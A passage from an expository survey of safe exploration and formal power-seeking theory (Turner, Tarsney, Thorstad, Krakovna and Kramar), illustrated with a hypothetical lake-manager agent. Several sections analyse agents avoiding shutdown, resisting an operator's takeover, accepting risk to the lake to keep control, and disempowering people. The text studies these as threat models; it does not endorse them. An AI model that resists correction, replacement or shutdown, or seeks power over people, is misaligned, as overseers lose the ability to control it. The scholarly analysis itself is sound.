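Another approach restricts exploration to states the agent can return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that standard learning methods assume any state can be reached from any other, but most physical systems would break before the agent had explored much. Their method searches for the most informative policy among those that preserve the ability to return. In tests that included simulated Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods. Moldovan and Abbeel describe the method as safe but possibly suboptimal, since it may reject a safe policy that it can't show to be safe.

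Later methods start from a small set of safe states and enlarge it. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a rover's past measurements to infer whether nearby ground is safe. The rover visits a new place only after establishing that the place is safe and that it can get back. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) extends the approach to systems whose laws of motion are partly unknown. As the agent collects data, it rules out some possible laws and can safely go further. The paper proves that the agent explores as much as it safely can, up to a chosen precision, within a limited time.

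Random events make returning harder to guarantee, because an action that usually leads back may lead elsewhere. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) handles this with a rule for which new states the agent may enter. The agent starts with the states that are safe to be in and repeatedly removes those from which it might not get back to its established safe area, until there are none left to remove. A random event may carry it outside that area for a while, as long as it stays somewhere safe and still has a route back. The final version of the rule requires a return path that can withstand one random deviation, so two in a row could still leave the agent stranded.

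A less strict method lets the agent explore and switches to a separate recovery policy when it gets into trouble. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated running robot trained this way earned about as much reward as one trained with a standard method, but fell far less often. A four-legged robot trained this way had the highest reward and the fewest falls of the methods compared, though it still depended partly on the recovery policy. The method behaved differently in an environment where the recovery policy was unreliable.

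On the lake, a strict version of any of these rules would forbid the hard test at every level of risk, even at 1%, where the test is worth more than three gentle samples (2.97 versus 2.84). The designer would also have to decide what counts as returning. If the lake manager's state includes only its own sensors and gates, the manager could kill every fish and still return to where it started. The rule protects the fish only if that state also includes their survival.

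## Whether keeping options open counts as seeking power

A lake manager that refuses the hard test keeps its options open, whether it does so for the fish or to preserve its own access. Someone who knows the manager's decision rule can check it against several formal definitions of power. Yet by the best-known measure, once it accounts for learning, choosing the hard test seeks more power than refusing it.

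### Average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and collects a reward R(s) in each state s. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. The POWER of a state is

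POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could expect from s under a given goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into a per-step average, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. One action counts as seeking more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

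In the main example, an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down, and it can never reverse that choice. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay in either. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and must leave the other after a single step. Shutdown is one state that lasts forever. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In the right room the agent gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. After shutdown it gets a single random number, which averages 1/2. The table is for a very patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward.

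| Choice | POWER | Share of random goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left room | 0.58 | 29% |
| Right room | 0.67 | 47% |

The agent has a clear tendency to stay on, but shutting down is still best for about one goal in four.

The lake has a similar structure. Its possible outcomes are a living lake with the right treatment, a living lake with the wrong treatment, and a dead lake. If the manager already knew the lake's state, it could choose between the two treatments as long as the lake lived, so a living lake would have a POWER of 2/3 and a dead one 1/2. The gentle sample would keep POWER at 2/3, while the hard test would give an expected POWER of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.63, so choosing the gentle sample would count as seeking more POWER.

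But the answer reverses because the manager doesn't know the lake's state. After one gentle sample, it gets the treatment outcome it wants only 3 times in 4. Its average is then 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.58, because the worse of two random numbers averages 1/3. The hard test still gives 0.63, because it reveals the state. By this measure, choosing the hard test counts as seeking more power at any risk below 50%, while the manager itself would accept a risk of at most 8.3%. The thresholds differ so much because a dead lake is worth 1/2 on average under random goals but 0 to the manager. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems only for agents that can see the state, so this calculation extends their formula beyond what they proved.

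An action that leads to more POWER isn't always better for most goals. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one route leads to a hub that can reach three final states and a shortcut leads to only two of them. The hub has a POWER of 3/4 and the shortcut 2/3. The shortcut is still best for two-thirds of random goals, for which going through the hub would only delay the agent.

POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. Anyone could buy a winning lottery ticket by taking the right sequence of actions, but we wouldn't normally say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, which replaces the best policy with the one the agent would actually find. This version suits real agents better, but using it requires knowing how well the agent plans.

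### What "most goals" means

An average over goals depends on how probable each goal is. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing the probabilities by counting permutations, which are all the ways to reassign a goal's rewards among the states. The lake manager values its three outcomes at 3, 2 and 0, and there are six ways to assign those numbers. The dead lake gets the 3 in two of them, and an outcome with a living lake gets it in the other four.

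The notation f ≥most g means that, for every goal, at least as many of its permutations make f larger than g as make g larger than f. The same definition works for a probability distribution over goals.

The theorems also need a way to compare options. Let F(s) be the set of all the patterns of visits the agent could produce from s, where a pattern records how often it would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in F(s′) into a pattern in F(s). The right room contains a copy of the left one in this sense, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left, and can also stay in the second spot. The two main theorems are:

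1. States with more options tend to have more POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′).
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. If the patterns available after action a contain a copy of those available after action a′, then P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal).

The second theorem also requires that the agent can reach the two sets of states only through those two actions. The proofs pair each goal that favours the smaller set of options with one that favours the larger set, by swapping the labels. No two goals share a partner, so at least as many goals favour the larger set as the smaller one. A further result shows that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend not to stay forever in any given state if they could settle in others. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which they can't leave.

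Having more options isn't enough to make an action best for most goals if the larger set of options does not contain a copy of the smaller one. Suppose one action gives a cherry for certain. Another lets the agent choose between an apple and a banana, but it gets the fruit it chose only 70% of the time and the other fruit the rest of the time. If the three fruits are worth 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the cherry is best in four of the six possible orders, because the choice between the other two is unreliable.

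### Agents that don't maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument doesn't depend on maximising. It needs only a decision rule whose choice someone can redirect by changing a setting θ, such as its utility function. Let p(A | θ) be the probability that the rule selects an outcome in set A. The rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if the following holds for every setting that makes it favour A:

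- n different permutations of the setting make it favour B instead
- no two of the original settings lead to the same permuted one

In that case, at least n times as many permutations favour B as favour A. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations favour B.

A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes worth at least some threshold. In the lake example, A is the dead lake, B contains the two living outcomes, and n is 2. With a threshold of 3, the satisficer picks the dead lake in two permutations and a living one in four. With a threshold of 2, two outcomes always qualify. The satisficer is then certain to pick a living lake in two permutations and equally likely to pick either kind in the other four, so no permutation makes it favour the dead lake. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to every rule that depends only on the outcomes' expected utilities.

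A rule that always makes the same choice is not retargetable, and neither is an agent that can't learn to do anything else. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has a key in the first room and a sword farther on. An algorithm that explores too poorly to leave the first room stays there whatever its rewards, while one that explores well stays if the key is worth more and leaves if the sword is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be easier to retarget. If so, the lack of a tendency to seek power in a weak agent is poor evidence about a strong one.

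The result also depends on whether rewards are attached to moves or to later outcomes. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If rewards are attached directly to the moves, the player will usually pick one of the other four and die, but if they are attached to later outcomes, it will usually climb down, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. Applying the theorem to the lake manager therefore requires knowing whether the manager values the tests themselves or what happens to the lake.

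### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow models an unknown goal differently. The agent may care about every detail of how the world turns out, including how it got there. Gallow therefore assigns a random value to each complete way the world could go. These values are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. In a single choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if the options are survival and destruction. Three biases appear in decisions with more options or a series of choices.

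An agent choosing among three or more options is somewhat more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance, if its values are drawn at random from a bell curve. Gallow measures an option's predictability by √(Σ p²), where the p are the probabilities of its possible results. This is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a fair coin toss. The bias can be small. In one example, three options that differ in predictability have about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen. On the lake, the bias slightly favours the hard test followed by the right treatment, which has an 80–20 split and scores 0.82, over the gentle sample, which has a 75–25 split and scores 0.79.

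Suppose the agent will later choose between prizes a and b, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever prize it now prefers. It therefore has three possible outcomes to compare: changing its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting a, or keeping them and getting b. If the values it now places on these outcomes are random draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

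The bias towards having more choices later can be much larger. Suppose an agent sees one prize a day for ten days and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. An agent that settles on a complete plan at the start has ten plans to choose from, and nine of them begin by waiting. If it is equally likely to choose each plan, it waits on the first day 90% of the time. An agent that decides afresh each day compares the first prize with the best of the nine still to come, so it also waits 90% of the time. With 100 prizes, both wait 99% of the time. But waiting carries no penalty in this game, and Gallow warns that the two kinds of agent may show biases of different sizes in other decisions.

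Wanting more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most nine rounds, there are ten plans, and only one involves never playing. An agent equally likely to choose any plan would play at least once 90% of the time. An agent that decides afresh at each step is less inclined to play, but Gallow finds that it is still biased towards the gamble.

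Gallow also found no general bias towards acquiring resources. Whether an agent leans towards acquiring them depends on the decision, and the effects of new technology may be hard to predict, which would count against seeking it. A bias towards more choices doesn't clearly favour getting rid of people either, since other people tend to confront an agent with more decisions. This bias matters most for the lake. It could lead an agent to preserve the lake for later treatments, or to risk it on a test that would open up many new treatments.

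### Four ways to rank situations by power

Tarsney looks for statements about power that hold for a much wider range of random goals. A random agent maximises expected utility, and three conditions apply to the distribution of its utility function:

- swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely function
- no range of functions has zero probability
- the agent almost never values all outcomes equally

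The agent breaks ties at random. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if every such agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

In each situation, the agent can bring about a certain set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways.

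| Ranking | A situation gives more power if its set of lotteries… | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | contains all of the other's and more | Strict |
| Interiority | contains all of the other's, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | contains all of the other's and more, after someone relabels the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | contains all of the other's with room to spare, after someone relabels the outcomes | Strict |

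Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent because an extra option may not change which path agents choose. In Tarsney's example, one path gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 take the first path and agents with the opposite preference take the second, so the extra option doesn't make the second path more popular.

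Free information counts as power by inclusion because the agent can always ignore it, which is the same reason Good's theorem holds. Without a test, the manager has a 50% chance of applying the right treatment whatever it does. After one gentle sample, it can set this chance anywhere from 25% to 75% by following the reading, doing the opposite, or mixing the two. Three samples widen the range to between 16% and 84%. Two samples provide more bits of information than one but no more power, because the range stays the same.

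Survival counts as power by inclusion if a surviving agent could get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing. Similarly, a living lake includes the outcome of a dead one only if the manager could still destroy the lake later, in which case waiting preserves both possibilities. Otherwise, the two situations are comparable only after relabelling the outcomes.

None of the four rankings can compare the gentle sample with the hard test. The chance of a dead lake is fixed at 0 in the gentle sample and 20% in the hard test, so neither set of lotteries contains the other, even after relabelling. A random agent is still more likely to choose the hard test, which is better in at least four of the six permutations of any goal that values the three outcomes differently. With the manager's values of 3, 2 and 0, the gentle sample is better in only the two permutations that give the dead lake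 the 0, one of which is the manager's actual goal.

### Why no ranking is complete

Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can cover every pair of situations. With three outcomes, the proof compares two abilities:

- ruling out any one outcome, which leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each
- making any one outcome more likely, which gives it a probability of 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each

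An easily pleased agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, and 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5 if it makes a good outcome more likely. A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. Its expected utility is 1/2 if it rules out one of the outcomes it values at 0, and 3/5 if it makes its favourite more likely.

If an agent values the best outcome at 1, the worst at 0 and the middle one at b, ruling out the worst is better than making the best more likely whenever b is greater than 1/3. For the lake manager, b is 2/3, so it would rule out the dead lake. If it counted only the treatment, b would be 0 and it would prefer to make the right treatment more likely. A population of random agents could consist almost entirely of agents with either preference and still meet Tarsney's conditions, so any ranking that puts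 one of these abilities above the other would be wrong for some population.

This limit matters less as power becomes nearly absolute. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, so no agent could do better with another option. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can give any one of them a probability of 98%, leaving the other two at 1% each. This is better than being able to rule one outcome out, unless the middle outcome is worth at least 98% as much as the best. Almost every expected-utility maximiser would want this ability if it could get it without giving anything up. Tarsney adds that getting it may still require giving up too much, and that near-absolute power may never be available in a world of many competing agents.

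### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorems to argue that AI will be dangerous. The first is that they don't support the alarming claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown or put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, and an agent might do either to save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

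Tarsney suggests, as a partial answer, that power becomes a contest when agents want different things and refuse to defer to one another. If a group orders a pizza and everyone will go along with any suggestion, each person has absolute power over the toppings and nobody loses any. Avoiding shutdown is a contest for power if people want to switch the agent off and it won't let them.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the universe into regions and adds up the agent's utility over all of them. The agent can use resources from one region in another. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that brings in new resources from a region and returns everything it uses. If the agent doesn't care what happens in that region, it loses nothing by carrying out the plan, and it gains if the resources are useful elsewhere. An agent therefore wouldn't leave people alone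 just because it was indifferent to them. In this model, it trades with others only while trade brings more than taking what they have. The paper also gives an example suggesting that a region isn't necessarily safe even if the agent does care about it.

Together, these replies connect power-seeking to harm when the aims conflict, the agent doesn't care enough about the people affected, and taking their resources requires little effort. Thorstad is right that the theorems about shutdown don't establish any of these conditions. For example, people could make their resources hard to take by resisting.

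### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other but can never leave. The states might differ only in how many sheep the agent is counting. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains copies of both rooms, and the theorem then implies that agents tend to enter it. In the lake example, suppose there is a lamp with five colours that works only when the lake is dead. The best of five random numbers averages 5/6, so a dead lake with the lamp would have more POWER than a living lake with two treatments.

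This leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would see that all its states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and it can't show that they will avoid ordinary shutdown either.

A defender who accepts that agents would enter Dreamland can reply that the example works only if they must decide at once. In Thorstad's version, going into either room closes off Dreamland for good. If Dreamland stayed open, an agent that remained outside could still enter later. Staying out would then keep more options open, and an agent that put off entering indefinitely would not have been made safe. Many real off switches are similar, because an agent that stays on today can still be switched off tomorrow.

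A defender who denies that agents would enter can use Tarsney's ranking by inclusion, which doesn't count states. It ranks survival above shutdown if a surviving agent could get the same result as shutdown by doing nothing, however many harmless states someone adds. This supports the claim that random agents are more likely to survive than to shut down when they have that choice, but not any estimate of how much more likely, because those estimates came from counting states. The objection therefore most weakens the large ratios, which a designer can change by describing the same situation with more or fewer states.

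### Whether permuted goals predict real ones

The third and most serious objection is that permutations of an agent's values help to predict its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. It acts on those values, even though most permutations of them would make it avoid shutdown. Thorstad compares this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make the person a robber, but an ordinary upbringing makes that swap very unlikely. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit a crime.

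In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) reply by permuting only the parts of the goal that training leaves undetermined. They consider all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

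Now suppose the agent enters a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training doesn't constrain the rewards there, so any permutation of them fits the training equally well. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can visit repeatedly produces a goal that favours staying on, because the agent can collect the high reward more than once. Again ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown if there are n such states, or at least 90% if there are nine.

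Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must have learned a goal drawn at random from those that fit its training. There must be finitely many states and actions, γ must be high, and no reward may be negative. This last condition excludes some reasonable designs. For example, a manager that receives only penalties, such as when the water is too high or too low, may prefer shutdown because it ends the penalties.

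The remaining dispute with Thorstad is about the random draw. Krakovna and Kramar show that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that avoid shutdown, so that behaviour is weak evidence of safety in a very different situation. They don't show that training is equally likely to produce each of those goals. A system that has learned that people value a living lake will probably not treat a dead reservoir as desirable just because it has never seen a reservoir. How far such lessons carry over depends on the trained systems, and we can't determine it by counting permutations. Tarsney points out that the exact odds may matter little for policy, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry people.

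Someone who knows the lake manager's actual utility function doesn't need to count goals. Suppose a human operator offers to take over after the gentle sample and keep the lake safe. If the operator would choose the right treatment 75% of the time, the result is worth 2.75 whether or not the operator takes over, so the manager has no reason to resist. If the operator would be right only 60% of the time, handing over control yields 2.6. The manager then has a reason to keep control, but it would give up at most 0.15 to do so, which is less than it would lose by accepting a 6% risk to the lake.

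## What having many objectives changes in the power-seeking argument

The lake manager would give up at most 0.15 to stop a less accurate operator from taking over. Thorstad argues that limits like this are normal for agents with several goals, and that arguments for catastrophic power-seeking tend to overlook them. Thorstad has many uses for money, but would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

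Showing that power is useful therefore doesn't prove that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. As Thorstad points out, most people want a salary, few rob banks, and very few would like to rule the world even if they could.

For an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of its objectives, power is worth taking only if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. Thorstad describes two ways this comparison could lead the agent to disempower people. Under "catastrophic underweighting", the agent gives human disempowerment much too little negative weight. Under "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that realistic gains toward that goal outweigh the harm.

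Suppose the manager has a sixth objective, that people keep control of the lake. If the manager's own control is worth 0.15 to it, any weight above 0.15 on the new objective makes it hand over control. A weight of 0.05 would be underweighting, and the manager would keep control. Swamping could occur if the manager ran 1,000 such lakes. Its control would then be worth 150, so a weight of 10 on people's control, which is enough for one lake, would be too low.

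Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large. The known failures mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to use keys to open chests but learned to collect keys for their own sake. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that a model can recognise a bad reading of its instructions, but is only weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do with a real opportunity to take power.

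### One utility function with many goals

An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of its objectives still has a single utility function, so the theorems about power apply to it. For example, if sixteen objectives have scores drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, their average meets Tarsney's conditions. If one situation offers all the options of another and more, an agent that maximises this average is therefore still more likely to choose the first.

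This is correct, but it doesn't answer Thorstad. Someone who refuses to rob a bank may also be maximising a single utility function, one in which the harm outweighs the money. Tarsney's rankings predict which of two situations an agent will choose when it gives up nothing else to get there. Tarsney also shows that an agent with any preferences will accept a small enough risk to expand its options in every direction. Depending on the utility function, the largest risk it will accept could be 30% or one in a billion.

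Another reply is that a thousand goals may be no safer than one if none of them concerns people. More goals raise the chance that at least one favours people, but that goal may have little effect. Suppose an agent divides its resources among a thousand equally weighted goals, one of which is human welfare. If each goal's score rises in proportion to the resources it gets, the agent gives everything to the goal whose score rises most per unit of resources, which probably isn't human welfare. If returns diminish logarithmically, every goal gets an equal share, so human welfare gets 0.1%. This could be enough for everyone to live well if the agent controls a great deal, but it would be a tiny part of what people might have had. And if the agent's idea of human welfare is slightly wrong, even a large share might not help.

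An agent might also dislike power-seeking for its own sake. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could stop any agent from seeking power, so we can't be certain that an agent with unknown goals would seek it. But if we know nothing about its goals, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so the usefulness of power still makes the agent more likely than not to seek it.

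The size of this effect depends on how strong such attitudes can be. Suppose power is worth 0.25 to an agent as a means, and its attitude to seeking power adds a random amount between −1 and 1. The agent seeks power whenever the total is positive, which happens 62.5% of the time. If the attitude can range from −10 to 10, this falls to about 51%. So when an agent could have a strong attitude to power in either direction, the usefulness of power is a poor guide to whether the agent will seek it.

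Thorstad can respond that we know something about the goals of trained agents. Developers choose much of what these agents learn from, and an agent that has learned human values is more likely than one with random goals to be averse to robbing or disempowering people. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents have random goals, and allows that they might predictably be disinclined to seek power. His symmetry argument therefore works against someone who only points out that an agent could have such an aversion, but not against someone with evidence that training produces one.

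### Goals that belong to a larger plan

Some alignment researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion from the difference between final and instrumental goals. They argue that an agent pursuing an instrumental goal has reasons not to wreck the other parts of its plan. Someone whose only final goal is to bake one cake doesn't care if the oven melts afterwards. But if they rush to the shop for cocoa powder, they have a reason not to smash the eggs on the way, because they need those for the cake too.

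These reasons apply to more things in a restaurant, where a cook who doesn't know what the next customers will order has reason to spare any ingredients and tools their orders might require. The cook should also leave the eggs where the other cooks can find them. Counter space and clean plates are useful for almost every dish, so a cook who cared only about one cake might take them all, while one who wants the restaurant to succeed keeps them available to everyone.

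The researchers suggest building an AI that treats all its goals this way, perhaps with no final goal above them. It would avoid damaging what most plans need, behave predictably and make it easy for others to find out what it is doing. They hope this would also make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

Critics object that the cooks cooperate because they share a purpose. The same cook might cheat a taxi driver across town, and keeping the kitchen in good order for cooks doesn't make it a good home for cockroaches. The researchers reply that an agent that protected the things most plans need would also protect most people's plans. This helps people only as far as they need the same things as the other plans the agent considers. Many plans need energy and raw materials, but a plan carried out by machines may not need food or breathable air.

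A good plan can also sacrifice some of its parts. For example, a restaurant may close for renovation and leave its cooks without work for months. Conflict is a harder case, because defeating an opponent means making the opponent's plans fail. An agent powerful enough to manage without anyone's cooperation also loses a practical reason to leave other people's plans intact. Strict rules against interference might protect those plans, but they could stop the agent from doing anything useful.

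The argument gives a manager that is part of a larger water company more reason to protect the lake than to protect its own position. The manager has good reason to refuse the hard test, since the company needs a living lake for many other purposes. But the manager has no reason to insist on running the lake if someone else can do it equally well.

### Preserving the lake and keeping control of it

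To see the difference, suppose an operator removes the manager after it has taken one gentle sample but before it has applied a treatment. The operator doesn't know the sample's result and chooses a treatment at random. The lake survives, but the treatment is now right half the time instead of three times in four.

The table compares three versions of the manager. In the third, fish, drinking water, flood storage and recreation count only if the manager itself looks after them. The last column assumes the manager could avoid removal only by doing something that might destroy the lake.

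| What the manager values | Utility if it stays | Utility if removed | Loss | Highest risk to the lake it would accept to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Treatment, and four objectives that need a living lake | 2.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Treatment, and four objectives that need its own management | 2.75 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 82% |

If the four other objectives need only a living lake, they don't change what the manager loses by being removed, but they make it much less willing to endanger the lake to stay in charge. If those objectives need the manager's own work, it loses nine times as much by being removed and would accept an 82% chance of killing the lake to avoid that.

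A designer could create this dependence by accident. Rewarding the manager for every fish it keeps alive sounds much like rewarding it for every living fish, but only the first reward stops when someone else takes over. The manager may also be hard to replace because nobody else knows how to run the gates. It then has a reason to stay for the sake of the fish, and training a replacement would remove that reason.

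Sharing information can do the same. If the manager gives the operator the sample result, the operator can choose the right treatment three times in four. A manager whose objectives require only a living lake then loses nothing by leaving. A manager that values being the one who manages the lake still loses 2, because sharing the result doesn't make the operator's work count as its own.

### Sixteen objectives

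The effect of adding objectives depends on whether they all concern the same outcomes. Suppose an agent will get one of two outcomes at random unless it acquires enough influence to choose between them. If it has one objective, which gives each outcome a random score from 0 to 1, the better outcome scores 2/3 on average and a randomly picked one scores 1/2. Being able to choose therefore raises the agent's average score by 1/6.

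Now suppose the agent has sixteen equally weighted objectives with independent random scores for the same two outcomes. Each outcome is good for some objectives and bad for others, so the average scores of the two outcomes are usually close. For n objectives, the average gain from choosing is about

gain ≈ ½ × √(2/π) × √(1/(6n))

With sixteen objectives, the gain is 0.04, about a quarter of what it is with one. In Tarsney's terms, the utilities cluster tightly, so the agent mainly wants influence over the few outcomes that stand out.

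However, the average gain stays at 1/6 if each objective has its own pair of outcomes and the agent can choose in every pair, because the agent then never has to trade one objective off against another. For example, an agent with sixteen objectives might control sixteen lakes, each of which matters to only one objective.

The share of agents that choose to gain influence also depends on how much doing so lowers their scores. The table shows this share for agents with random goals when gaining influence lowers the score of every objective by 0.1, and when it lowers the score of only one objective by 0.1.

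| Objectives | Average gain per objective | Share that would pay 0.1 on every objective | Share that would pay 0.1 on one objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.17 | 64% | 64% |
| Sixteen, with the same two outcomes | 0.04 | 5% | 90% |
| Sixteen, each with its own pair | 0.17 | 99% | Almost 100% |

If gaining influence harms every objective, an agent with sixteen objectives about the same two outcomes is much less likely to seek influence than an agent with one objective. If it harms only one objective, the agent with sixteen is more likely to seek influence, because the harmed objective has only a sixteenth of the total weight. In both cases, an agent whose objectives each have their own outcomes is the most likely to seek influence.

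These figures are only an illustration, and the assumption of independent scores is particularly unrealistic. For example, the lake manager's four other objectives all need a living lake, so they never cancel each other out. Real agents probably have some objectives that agree, some that conflict and some that concern different things. Knowing that an agent has many objectives isn't enough to predict whether it will seek more power than an agent with one.

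### Whether curiosity by itself leads to power-seeking

One of an agent's objectives might be curiosity. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that curiosity can lead to power-seeking for a different reason from the usual one. They argue that an agent may seek power to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions available, even if power doesn't immediately increase its reward.

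The argument concerns AIXI, an idealised agent proposed by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment a computer could simulate and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which would take unlimited computing power. A variant called Self-AIXI avoids some of this planning by learning to predict its own actions. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible policies, ζ, and updates the weights as it observes its own actions. Under suitable assumptions, its results approach AIXI's.

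The argument then has four steps:

1. Computing an agent's empowerment requires working out, from later events, which actions the agent took.
2. This is usually too hard to do exactly, so researchers use an approximation. The result is called variational empowerment, and it can't exceed the true value.
3. Hayashi and Takahashi use the optimal policy π* for the exact calculation and Self-AIXI's mixture ζ for the approximation. This gives the formula: variational empowerment = empowerment − Σ D(π* ‖ ζ). Here D measures how far the mixture is from the optimal policy at each step. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two match.
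4. As Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that the agent maximises empowerment and therefore tends to seek states with more options.

The last conclusion doesn't follow, because variational empowerment can rise without the agent gaining any influence. Suppose the lake's gate always produces the water level the manager orders, and the manager orders high or low water equally often, so the true empowerment is 1 bit. If the approximation assigns 75% probability to the correct order, given the water level, the estimate is 0.58 bits. It rises to 0.85 bits at 90% and 1 bit at 100%, even though the gate works exactly as before.

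To show that the agent seeks power, the derivation would have to show that the agent prefers a gate with more empowerment to one with less. But the manager could learn to estimate its empowerment perfectly with either gate, and D would then be zero for both. Hayashi and Takahashi's claim that maximising reward often requires finding states with more control is the ordinary instrumental argument for power, and the formula doesn't strengthen it.

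Using the optimal policy in the formula is also a problem. Empowerment is the most information that any distribution of actions could carry, but an optimal policy's actions may carry little. If the best policy is always to order high water, its actions carry no information, even though the gate offers 1 bit of empowerment. Matching that policy perfectly would therefore not maximise empowerment.

Hayashi and Takahashi describe a choice between two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one of which gives the agent more control. They say an agent interested only in outside reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the region with more control. But AIXI also plans for later rewards, so it already has a reason to prefer that region if the extra control would be useful. An agent that seeks empowerment for its own sake would prefer it even if the control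 were useless, but only because its designer made empowerment a goal.

Curiosity and empowerment are also different goals. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, treats them as separate and conflicting and lists resource acquisition under empowerment alone, but doesn't prove this classification. Better evidence comes from the grid-world experiments by Mantiuk and colleagues, in which the two goals led to very different behaviour.

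A curious agent may still seek power because power makes it easier to learn. More computers, better instruments and protection from shutdown would let it run more experiments. Hayashi and Takahashi are therefore right to warn that an AI scientist whose only goal is to find the truth could be dangerous, even though their formula doesn't show it.

### Whether a curious AI would protect people

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. In July 2023, he described a plan for xAI to build an AI that was as curious and truthful as possible (Fortune, 2023). He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes a similar comparison between Earth and Mars.

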